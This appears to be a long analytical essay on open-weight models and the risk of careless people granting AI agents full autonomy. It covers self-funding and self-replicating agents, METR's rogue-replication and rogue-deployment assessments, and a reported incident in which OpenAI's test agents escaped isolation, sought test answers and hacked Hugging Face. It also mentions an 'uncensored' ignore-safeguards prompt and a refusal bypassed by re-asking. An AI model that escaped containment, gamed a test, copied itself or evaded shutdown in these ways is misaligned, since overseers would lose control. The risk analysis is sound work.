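### How much did open weights matter?

The table shows which model ran in each case and who could still have stopped it.

| Case | Model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | GPT models (closed) | Its user, OpenAI |
| Truth Terminal | A fine-tuned Llama (open-weight) | Ayrey, X |
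| Spore.fun | One language model for all the agents | The developers, X |
| Automaton | A choice of closed and open-weight models | Its creator, Conway Research, the provider of a closed model |
| OpenClaw | Whichever model the user connects | Its user, the provider of a closed model |

Open weights made a clear difference only to Truth Terminal. Ayrey could retrain the model on material that a closed provider might have refused to handle, but this gave the bot its personality, not its autonomy. Three of the four models named on Automaton's page, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are closed. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, is open-weight, but Conway's cloud service runs it for the agent, so the user doesn't need a copy of the weights.

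Defenders of open release can fairly conclude that people give autonomy to whatever model is convenient, and that withholding weights would have prevented few of these experiments. Opponents can reply that OpenAI or Anthropic could have cut off a dangerous agent running on its service, but that anyone who lost access could have moved to an open model. Both arguments seem right. The cases show that some people will grant autonomy whether or not weights are open. They provide little evidence of how much the ability to cut off access helps, because no model provider appears to have intervened in any of them.

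### Machines that run open models

Two security organisations, SentinelLABS and Censys, made the largest count of machines running open-weight models by scanning the internet for Ollama, a free program that lets people run such models on their own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

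SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most hosts came and went. The scans detected 36% of all hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts detected more than 100 times accounted for 76% of all observations. About 5,000 hosts had high capability and an average uptime of 87%.

Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running code or looking something up. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that people have connected the models to other software, but that probably goes too far, because many models are trained to call tools, and a host can advertise the ability even if its owner has never connected a tool. The scan also can't show whether a model is running in a loop, has any money or has somebody watching it.

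Owners often expose a host by mistake, perhaps when they only wanted to reach the model from a phone. An exposed host is evidence of carelessness about security, but not of a decision to let an AI act alone. The survey also misses far more owners than it finds, because it leaves out careful people, as well as reckless ones whose networks are properly configured.

The exposed machines make holders harder to count, because a stranger can send work to one while its owner pays for the electricity. Some people can therefore use an open-weight model without having a copy or the hardware to run one. The models available this way are modest. The most common ones on these hosts had between 8 and 14 billion parameters (weights), and most models were in compressed formats that fit on ordinary hardware.

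The survey found at least 201 hosts using a standard set of "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about one host in 870, and the true share is higher because the researchers could see only some of the instructions. This is better evidence of intent than the survey's larger numbers, since these owners made a deliberate choice, but that choice was about what the model may say rather than what it may do alone.

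### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring supervision, but it covers users of closed models. It found that about 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions run without any approvals, rising to over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Claude Code at that time asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the increase may come from users turning off a setting they never liked.

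Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something went wrong. This may be the better method, since people give individual requests little scrutiny. A high rate of automatic approval is therefore a poor measure of how many people would grant full autonomy.

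Most turns are also short. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released better models. Anthropic interprets this as people letting existing models do more as they came to trust them. These extreme users matter more to the weakest-actor argument than the typical user does, but 45 minutes of programming involves far less autonomy than trading for two weeks while the agent's owner is on holiday.

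Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the 73% figure may be too high. It could also be too low, because customers might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Some of the most autonomous agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency for profit, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

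People who run downloaded models might be more or less careful than these customers. Some chose an open model to avoid a company's restrictions. Others are hospitals or security teams that want to keep their data private and may supervise their agents closely.

### What this implies for p

The evidence makes very low values of p hard to believe, at least for small grants of autonomy. Suppose that 100 people were behind Wen's thousands of agents, and that ten million people could have done the same. Then p would be one in 100,000 for a single product in its first few days. If holders of open-weight models were a tenth as willing, p would still be one in a million.

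In the log-uniform example, there was a 45% chance that at least one of a million holders would make a grant in a year. If p is at least one in a million, that chance rises to about 95%. Both inputs are guesses, and Wen had reasons to exaggerate, but unless the estimates are far off, someone will probably give a popular model money and tools and leave it unsupervised.

The known cases are a biased sample because most came to light when their makers promoted them. Performance artists and cryptocurrency promoters wanted an audience, but a trader who stops checking an agent has no reason to tell anyone. People have therefore probably given AI agents autonomy more often than the public record shows, and the typical case is probably more ordinary than the known ones.

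The chance that a grant ends in catastrophe, h, is much harder to estimate. If 3,000 Automaton agents ran and none caused a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit for h of about one in 1,000. If h were that high, 1,000 more grants would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The true value for those agents was almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that is their limited abilities rather than the number of runs. The calculation also treats the agents as independent, although they shared a scaffold and a small choice of models, and its result does not apply to better models.

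The cases also don't show how often people with serious resources would make a grant. The richest agent, Truth Terminal, had the closest supervision. After hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account in October 2024, his team tightened security and moved the bot's assets to a safer wallet. That fits the idea that owners take more care when they have more to lose. If so, p would be lower for the grants that matter most. But Anthropic's data point the other way. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. A well-resourced holder would presumably want an agent for complex work. No survey seems to have counted unsupervised agents by how much money or computing power they have.

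## Could the least careful holder's agent do serious damage?

The danger of granting an agent full autonomy depends on the agent's resources. A bank's agent might have a data centre, a large budget and a team of engineers, while the lens trader's agent has $5,000 and a few online accounts. The chance that a grant ends in catastrophe, h, therefore varies widely between holders, and the premise that one grant can be enough to cause a catastrophe may be true of the bank but false of the trader.

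### What a leading open model costs to run

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a leading open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly 100 times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Most of the weights belong to 896 groups called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses 16 experts plus some shared weights, which together make up less than 4% of the total. The next token may need a different 16, so a computer has to keep nearly all the weights in fast memory, as AMD (2026), which makes AI chips, explains.

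AMD got K3 working on one server with eight of its top chips, set to handle up to 64 requests at once. It checked the model's answers on a standard mathematics test but published no speeds. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, also gives eight chips as the minimum. According to Northflank, another hosting company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a production service. One person running one agent doesn't need to serve many customers, so eight is the more relevant figure.

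Users discussing K3 on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page have informally estimated the hardware's cost. The hosted-service price in the last row comes from Thunder Compute, which rents out chips.

| Way to run K3 | Approximate cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 16 linked Nvidia desktop machines | $100,000 | Slow, and the user who proposed it had not yet run K3 this way |
| Used data-centre chips | At least $350,000 | Matching chips are hard to find |
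| 22 new Nvidia H100 chips | $550,000 to $660,000 | Covers the chips alone |
| A hosted service | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | The provider can cut the agent off |

Renting is cheaper at first. If a suitable chip costs $5 an hour (an assumed price), eight cost $960 a day, and the lens trader's $5,000 would last five days. On a hosted service, an agent that reads 20 million tokens a day and writes one million would cost $75 a day, so the money would last about two months. But the trader would then depend on a provider and wouldn't need a copy of the weights. The trader could also run a smaller open-weight model on cheaper hardware and accept a less capable agent.

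### From a million holders to a thousand

The effective number of holders is the number of people and organisations with the hardware, money and skill to make a grant of autonomy that could matter. The table below uses assumed figures throughout to show how this number might relate to the risk.

| Stage | Assumed share | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copy of the weights | | 1,000,000 holders |
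| Can run the model at a useful speed | 1 in 100 | 10,000 holders |
| Can keep it running for months | 1 in 5 | 2,000 holders |
| Can supply a large budget and a good scaffold | 1 in 2 | 1,000 holders |
| Make a grant in a given year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 grants |
| Set a goal, or allow an error, that could lead to catastrophe | 1 in 10 | 0.01 grants |
| The agent succeeds | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 catastrophes |

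A million holders is a high estimate for a file as large as K3's, and one in 10,000 is the top of the earlier range for p. With these numbers, the effective number of holders is 1,000, their h is one in 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 10,000 a year.

The same risk can also be calculated using all one million holders. They make 100 grants a year, nearly all of them harmless, so the average h is one in a million. Combining the small number of holders with this small h would be a mistake, because it counts most people's lack of means twice. Here it would make the risk look 1,000 times too low.

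The table assumes that the other 999,000 holders add nothing to the risk, although they make nearly all the grants. If one in 1,000 of their agents could earn or steal enough to become as dangerous as a well-equipped holder's agent, the total risk would double. If one in 100 could, it would be 11 times as high. Most holders' lack of money is therefore good protection only if their agents don't acquire much either.

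### Careless people with means

The case for a low h starts from the idea that careless holders tend to have less money and computing power. Acquiring a lot of either usually takes some planning, and people with more to lose may take more care, as Truth Terminal's owner did. If the 1,000 well-equipped holders in the example were ten times as careful as everyone else, the risk from their grants would fall tenfold.

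However, most holders with that much hardware are organisations, and the person who grants an agent autonomy need not own any of it. A doctoral student can leave an agent running on a university's computers, and an analyst can do the same at a hedge fund. If a firm has 500 employees who could do this, each with a one in 10,000 chance of doing so per year, there is a 5% chance each year that at least one will. That is nearly 500 times the chance in the table for a single holder. But firms have budget limits and security staff, so many of these agents would not stay unsupervised for long.

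Ample resources don't guarantee control either. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI companies, attacked Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, says the attack showed how hard it is to detect attacks by agents and trace their source, and predicts that this will get harder as more capable open-weight models spread. The episode is weak evidence about how often holders of such models will lose control of them, but it is a reason to doubt that only amateurs will.

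### Agents that pay their own way

If an agent can support itself, its owner's budget matters much less. Qu and colleagues call an AI system that could do this indefinitely a self-sovereign agent. It must be able to plan and act online without ongoing human participation or real-time oversight, acquire and allocate the resources it needs to keep running without a fixed sponsor, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its methods when conditions change.

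They describe four levels on the way there. A first-level agent is an ordinary tool that stops when its sponsor stops paying. A second-level agent covers its own costs, but anyone who controls its server or accounts can still stop it, however much money it has. A third-level agent can set up copies elsewhere, and a fourth-level agent can also revise its own code and strategy when a website bans it or a source of income ends.

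An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue, E[R], at least covers its operating costs over some period:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>model</sub> + C<sub>tools</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>transactions</sub> + C<sub>retries</sub>

The last term covers work wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a developer's figure of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, for running MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model. An agent with that income and no other costs would make a profit of $32 a week. The hosted K3 agent costs $75 a day, so it would lose $325 a week on the same work.

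To persist at the third level, agents must create working copies faster than other people shut them down:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

Qu and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, but an agent's profit limits how fast it can copy itself. Suppose the blogging agent gives each new copy enough money to run for a week. With a profit of $32 a week, it can afford a new copy about every five weeks, so the population grows only if the average copy survives longer than that. Even if copies last ten weeks on average, a line starting with one agent has a roughly even chance of dying out, because the first few may all be shut down before they reproduce. The copies would also compete with one another for readers, so each would earn less.

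Qu and colleagues accept that the economics are the main obstacle today. In a 2025 test, leading agents successfully completed about 2.5% of the freelance projects they were given. Better models have come out since, but no comprehensive test yet measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. Small mistakes early in a long job can also spoil everything that follows, and agents that revise their own instructions sometimes lose abilities.

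Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. They add that controls by cloud companies would make such agents rarer but not impossible, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. They make a good case that self-sovereign agents are possible, but a weaker one that the lens trader's agent would become one.

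Even an agent that reached the fourth level might do nothing worse than publish large numbers of bad blog posts. Qu and colleagues worry more about agents discovering that fraud pays better than honest work. They think good training would make this less likely, but holders of an open-weight model can undo that training.

Cryptocurrency makes some of this easier, because an agent can hold it without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring any other resource, since people so readily accept it for goods and services. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, but say researchers still need to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

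### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a similar threat called rogue replication. In this threat, AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. METR's version puts less emphasis on earning money honestly and more on surviving people's attempts to stop the system.

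METR tracks the progress of AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and that a model was estimated to need a time horizon of weeks to replicate autonomously.

In late 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but only about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate. Extending the trend under pessimistic assumptions, METR projected a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely within six months unless progress sped up sharply.

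METR considered more than task length. A rogue agent has to get past people looking for fraud, which takes much more reliability than passing a programming test. Agents also do worse in messy settings than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

A few months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was less reassuring. It assessed whether the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with METR could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR found that the models plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

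The report is about agents inside AI companies, which can already use powerful computers without paying for them. An agent that a hobbyist sets loose would have to find its own computers. But the best open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind the best closed ones, so anyone could soon be able to download a model with the abilities METR described.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found that open-weight models could copy themselves to other machines in simple, undefended test settings. This makes an h of practically zero harder to justify, but it provides little evidence about well-defended machines.

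Size is also an obstacle for the most capable open models. A working copy of K3 needs another server with about eight top chips, and the owner of such an expensive machine would probably notice someone else using it. Smaller models fit on many more computers but are generally less capable. An agent could avoid this by paying for a hosted model, but it would then depend on a provider again.

### How much computing does harm take?

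Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a single person could do serious damage by unleashing a capable agent. They imagine an agent that steals money as North Korea's hackers do, copies itself to scattered data centres and eventually takes over robots to attack people, though they admit robots are still rudimentary.

The same paper compares AI chips to uranium and urges governments to keep them away from terrorists. That advice makes most sense if someone with few chips is much less dangerous than someone with many. The two positions are compatible if an agent can get chips for itself, but the paper gives little evidence that current agents can.

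Large operations do need a lot of computing. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at about a thousand. If AMD's setting of 64 requests per server is a fair guide, running a thousand K3 agents at once would take 16 servers with 128 chips. At the assumed rental price, they would cost about $15,000 a day. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that for long, but a medium-sized company could.

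Other harms need very little computing. A million tokens of output from K3, enough text to fill about ten books, costs $15, and detailed advice on making a weapon would be far shorter. The difficult part is usually the laboratory work, which extra computing does not do, though an agent with money might hire people to do it. Lack of computing therefore protects better against harms that require many agents working at once, such as fraud on a huge scale or automated AI research, than against harms that depend on getting one thing right.

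Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than lack of computing power. A careless person with ordinary hacking software can do only the damage they know how to do, whereas an agent supplies much of the knowledge itself. An agent can also improve its own scaffold, so the example's requirement for a good scaffold would exclude fewer people as models get better. The owner still has to supply a goal, but "grow the business" is enough to keep an agent working for months.

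### Abilities that appear after release

A released model can become more capable even though its published weights never change, because people find ways to improve its performance. Meta released a Llama model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply teach such a model to reason at length before answering. Tests of the original model in 2024 would have missed the abilities it could gain from this training.

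An agent's performance also depends on its scaffold. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's own programming scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. Someone who tested it only with OpenAI's scaffold could have underestimated the model by a factor of almost three. METR doubted that a better scaffold would raise the result much further, which suggests that there are limits to what scaffolds can add.

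A test at release can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but not that it will remain harmless. The effective number of holders is also likely to grow as hardware gets cheaper. If prices halved every two years, the $100,000 set of desktop machines would cost $25,000 after four. More people could then run K3, and they would have better scaffolds and training data than its first users.

This matters less while developers keep releasing better open models, since people who want a powerful agent will mostly use the newest one. It would matter most if releases stopped, because the last open model would then be the best one available for years, and everybody trying to improve an open model would be working on it. Defenders would also have had longer to prepare for it.

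### Can evidence settle the value of h?

Some of the disagreement is about facts that are fairly easy to check. At current hardware prices, most individuals cannot run K3 on their own machines, but a small business can. Researchers could also test whether agents can support themselves by giving a few hundred supervised agents $5,000 each, letting them look for legal work, and publishing the full accounts after six months. If none of 300 agents made a lasting profit, the rule of three would put the chance for a similar agent below about 1%. In the funnel example, a 1% chance of getting rich would still make the total risk 11 times as high, so a reassuring result would need a much larger experiment. That result would also apply only to the models tested and would not cover theft.

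The link between carelessness and lack of means is harder to study, but cloud companies have some of the data. They know how much computing power each customer rents and could survey the largest customers about how they supervise their agents. The survey would miss people who own their hardware, and it wouldn't detect customers who lie.

Researchers can't establish from experience how likely a well-equipped agent is to cause a catastrophe. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 grants to such agents without a catastrophe to show that h is below one in 1,000. In the funnel example, well-equipped holders make one grant every ten years, so this would take 30,000 years. Even with 1,000 times as many grants, it would take 30 years, and the models would have changed many times by then. Researchers can test the separate abilities that a catastrophe would require, but they can't safely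 test the whole sequence, because a trial against real defences would itself be an attack.

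## Can stronger and more careful actors offset the weakest one?

How often a grant ends in catastrophe depends on both the agent and who tries to stop it. Banks, software companies, governments and AI developers all have reasons to stop a runaway agent, and most of them have more money and better models than the lens trader. If they can stop it or quickly repair the damage, h is low no matter how careless the weakest holder is.

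### How far behind are open models?

The usual reason for optimism is that closed models are ahead of downloadable ones. Each ability appears in some closed model months before it appears in a downloadable one, so the closed model's owner can see the danger coming and other people can prepare.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of how the models compare than of what they could do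 to a well-run company.

Other estimates cover more than hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
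| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The private benchmarks are probably the fairer test, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Either way, the lag is well under a year.

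How much defenders can do with that time depends on how fast they work. Suppose a closed model reveals a new way to break into a common type of machine, and every three months the owners fix half of the machines that are still vulnerable. If an open model catches up after ten months, about 10% of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with about 40% if it catches up after four.

The company that owns the closed model has more time than this because it can use the model before releasing it, which a hospital usually can't do. Developers of open models can add a little time by announcing a release in advance. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Two weeks may be enough to fix a serious flaw in one program, but not to replace a hospital's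 old equipment.

### Would small disasters come first?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about risks from AI, uses open models' lag behind the big companies' models to argue against fighting open models now. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe. If the big companies learn how and open models stay dangerous, he expects the companies' lead of about six months to give everyone time to plan, and he expects defenders to have the advantage even after that.

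For deliberate misuse, Alexander relies more on how governments react to disasters. They hate preparing for one but respond strongly, even excessively, once it has happened. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Hacking is not, because governments would restrict open models after criminals had done some billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet became unusable.

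Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI will make their attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. If AI helped an anthrax campaign kill two people instead of one, governments would panic and ban everything.

Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be too rare to give a warning in time, which would weaken this argument. If effectiveness doubled every four months, going from twice to 1,000 times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. Righetti's estimates imply roughly one attempt to start an epidemic every 20 years even with AI help, so the chance of seeing no attempt in three years would be about 86%. Smaller attacks are presumably more common. Alexander expects AI to make all of them more frequent and thinks the hacking alone will get people's attention.

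A warning also has to come early enough to act on. Restrictions after a small disaster would stop the next release, but the model that caused it would still be on people's computers. That is tolerable if the same model could never cause a large disaster. But people keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, so a large disaster has to require much more capability than a small one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, agrees in *AI #179 Part 2* that smaller disasters would probably come first, but expects no serious reaction until something catastrophic happens or people get badly hurt. By then, Mowshowitz argues, a government that wanted to keep control might need to monitor what everybody does with their computers, which would restrict freedom far more than withholding the model would have. The early evidence is mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two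 members of Congress quickly introduced a bill to ensure that companies can shut down their models, but it doesn't cover open-weight models, since nobody can shut those down.

Careless grants of autonomy fit Alexander's prediction fairly well. Most unsupervised agents would do something crude and get caught, as the lens trader's agent might if it started selling lenses it didn't have. But an agent that was capable enough could avoid attention until nobody could stop it, and Alexander does not want to wait for one to appear.

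### Much stronger defenders

In the exchange with Dickson, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on a political reaction. He guessed that in 2028 some minor developer might release an open model as good as the best closed one from early 2027, but that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, this army would be especially good at finding terrorists who used the open model.

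Kokotajlo expects that even if the group succeeded, the superintelligences would know how to stop mirror life, or at least how to keep people safe while it spread. Mirror life (organisms made of mirror images of the usual molecules) worries biologists because immune systems might not recognise it.

The same lag gives closed models a larger lead when progress is faster. If the best models' abilities, by some measure, double every four months, a six-month lag puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2.8. If they double every two months, the factor is eight. This supports Kokotajlo's argument, since *AI 2027* predicts extremely fast progress. But the larger lead helps only with defences that AI can speed up, which excludes those that have to wait for a hospital's budget committee to meet.

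Dickson's main reply is that this would require worldwide surveillance backed by force. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson adds that Kokotajlo's forecast never mentions such a system, and that Dario Amodei has suggested treating some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity.

Dickson also objects on practical grounds that the best models could already give some help with biological weapons in early 2026, while the superintelligences that are supposed to protect us were "nowhere to be found". Dickson adds that even a country with the technology could not monitor the whole world alone, and cites a proposal for American and Chinese cooperation whose first step is merely to resume talks between the two governments.

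The objection about surveillance is weaker than it looks, at least for agents with full autonomy. An agent that acts in the world makes payments, rents servers and sends messages, so defenders may be able to notice what it does without spying on its owner. Limiting the damage after an attack also takes less surveillance than preventing one. Dickson's point about time is harder to answer. Suppose closed models can help design a dangerous virus in January, open models can do so in July, and AI that can defend against it arrives the next January but takes three months to deploy. The world would be exposed for nine months, from July to April, however strong the defence eventually became.

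### Patching once or stopping every attack

The balance between offence and defence varies by type of attack. Software is the best case for defenders, because a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw once for everyone. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

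A convincing phone call imitating someone's boss has no such fix. Defenders must stop each attempt, so with enough attempts, one will probably get past even a very good filter. A patch lowers h for every agent that would have used the flaw. A filter that catches nine attempts in ten also lowers h, but ten times as many grants would cancel the gain.

Finding and fixing a flaw is therefore close to a best-shot good, since one excellent team is enough, but installing the fix isn't, because each user has to do it. Suppose 200 million people use a browser and 99% of them update it promptly. An attacker who needs ten million machines at once can't get them through this flaw, but an agent that needs a single way into some company still has two million browsers to try. If breaching any one target is enough for the attacker, every target needs protection. If harm instead adds up across targets, as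 with most fraud, protecting 99% of them prevents about 99% of the harm.

A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Keeping the reports private may no longer be enough, because Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

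Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with a critic named Papadatos's reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue seems right about finding flaws and Papadatos about installing fixes, so the outcome of any particular attack depends on which step is slower.

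Defense looks harder in biology. One good laboratory might design a vaccine for everyone, but factories would then have to make billions of doses and health services would have to deliver them while the disease spreads.

### A well-equipped developer loses control

So far the strong actors have been the careful ones, but a strong actor can still be careless. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Many of them were looking for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had never planned to release.

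OpenAI unintentionally gave these agents something close to full autonomy for a while. The company had not applied its usual safeguards and monitoring to these tests. One team had noticed odd behaviour in late May, and the people who handled a related problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects open models to have similar abilities soon.

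The weakest holder of an open model is not the only source of risk, because a few companies run the world's most capable agents first. The lag before open models catch up gives defenders time, but it also means that some accidents will probably happen inside those companies before a hobbyist could cause them.

The incident also gives the weakest-actor argument some support. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally puts around the model can make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. If that figure applied to an open model, one holder who left out such precautions would pose as much risk as 100 who took them. If 1% of holders left them out, that group would account for about half the total risk.

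The defence worked fairly well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the analysis because it looked like hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any stolen passwords to another company.

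In this case a medium-sized defender used an open model against agents that ran on a closed one. It is the best single example for open release, but closed providers could remove much of the advantage by giving trusted defenders unfiltered access. The agents were also fairly easy opponents in one respect, because they were trying to get test answers rather than to survive. OpenAI could also quarantine the model once it understood what was happening, whereas the lens trader would still be away on holiday.

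### Compared with what?

If people would run unsupervised agents even without open weights, then open weights are responsible only for the risk they add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk and defines it as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search.

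Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. The first is to specify the threat, which for the lens trader might be that the agent starts stealing to keep its account full. The analyst then asks how much of this would happen without open models, and how well existing defences, such as banks' fraud checks, would cope. The fourth step is to look for evidence of what open models add. The last two are to judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the framework sets no exact criteria for the answer, so two people can follow all six steps and still disagree about whether a release is acceptable.

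Suppose people give AI agents full autonomy 1,000 times a year whether or not open models exist, and each time there is a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe if nobody can cut the agent off. The annual risk is about 1%. If everyone had to use hosted models, and providers cut off nine out of ten dangerous agents in time, the risk would be about 0.1%. The marginal risk of having open models at all is about 0.9 percentage points. But if one capable open model is already available, the marginal risk of releasing a second that is no better is close to zero.

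The choice of baseline is therefore very important. A developer who compares a new model with last month's open model will nearly always find a small difference. If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, none looks alarming, but together they add a full point. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but somebody also has to track the total.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They judged this risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, based on experience with earlier technology, and expected their assessment to change as models and defences improved.

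By 2026, assessors were more concerned. AISI says that releasing a highly capable hacking model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. When one open model occasionally refused a request, AISI got around the refusal by asking again. Tse and colleagues argue that an open release needs a wider margin of safety than a closed one with the same abilities, because few controls remain to catch misuse after the release. Neither assessment quantifies marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues also cover only intentional misuse, and Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, so the marginal risk of carelessly granting autonomy remains almost unstudied.

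### The letter, the reply and the fear of concentrated power

The argument became public and bitter in July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations eventually signed, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

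Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, it admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can undo a release, but says attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It calls for protections that respond to demonstrated harms and asks governments to avoid premature restrictions.

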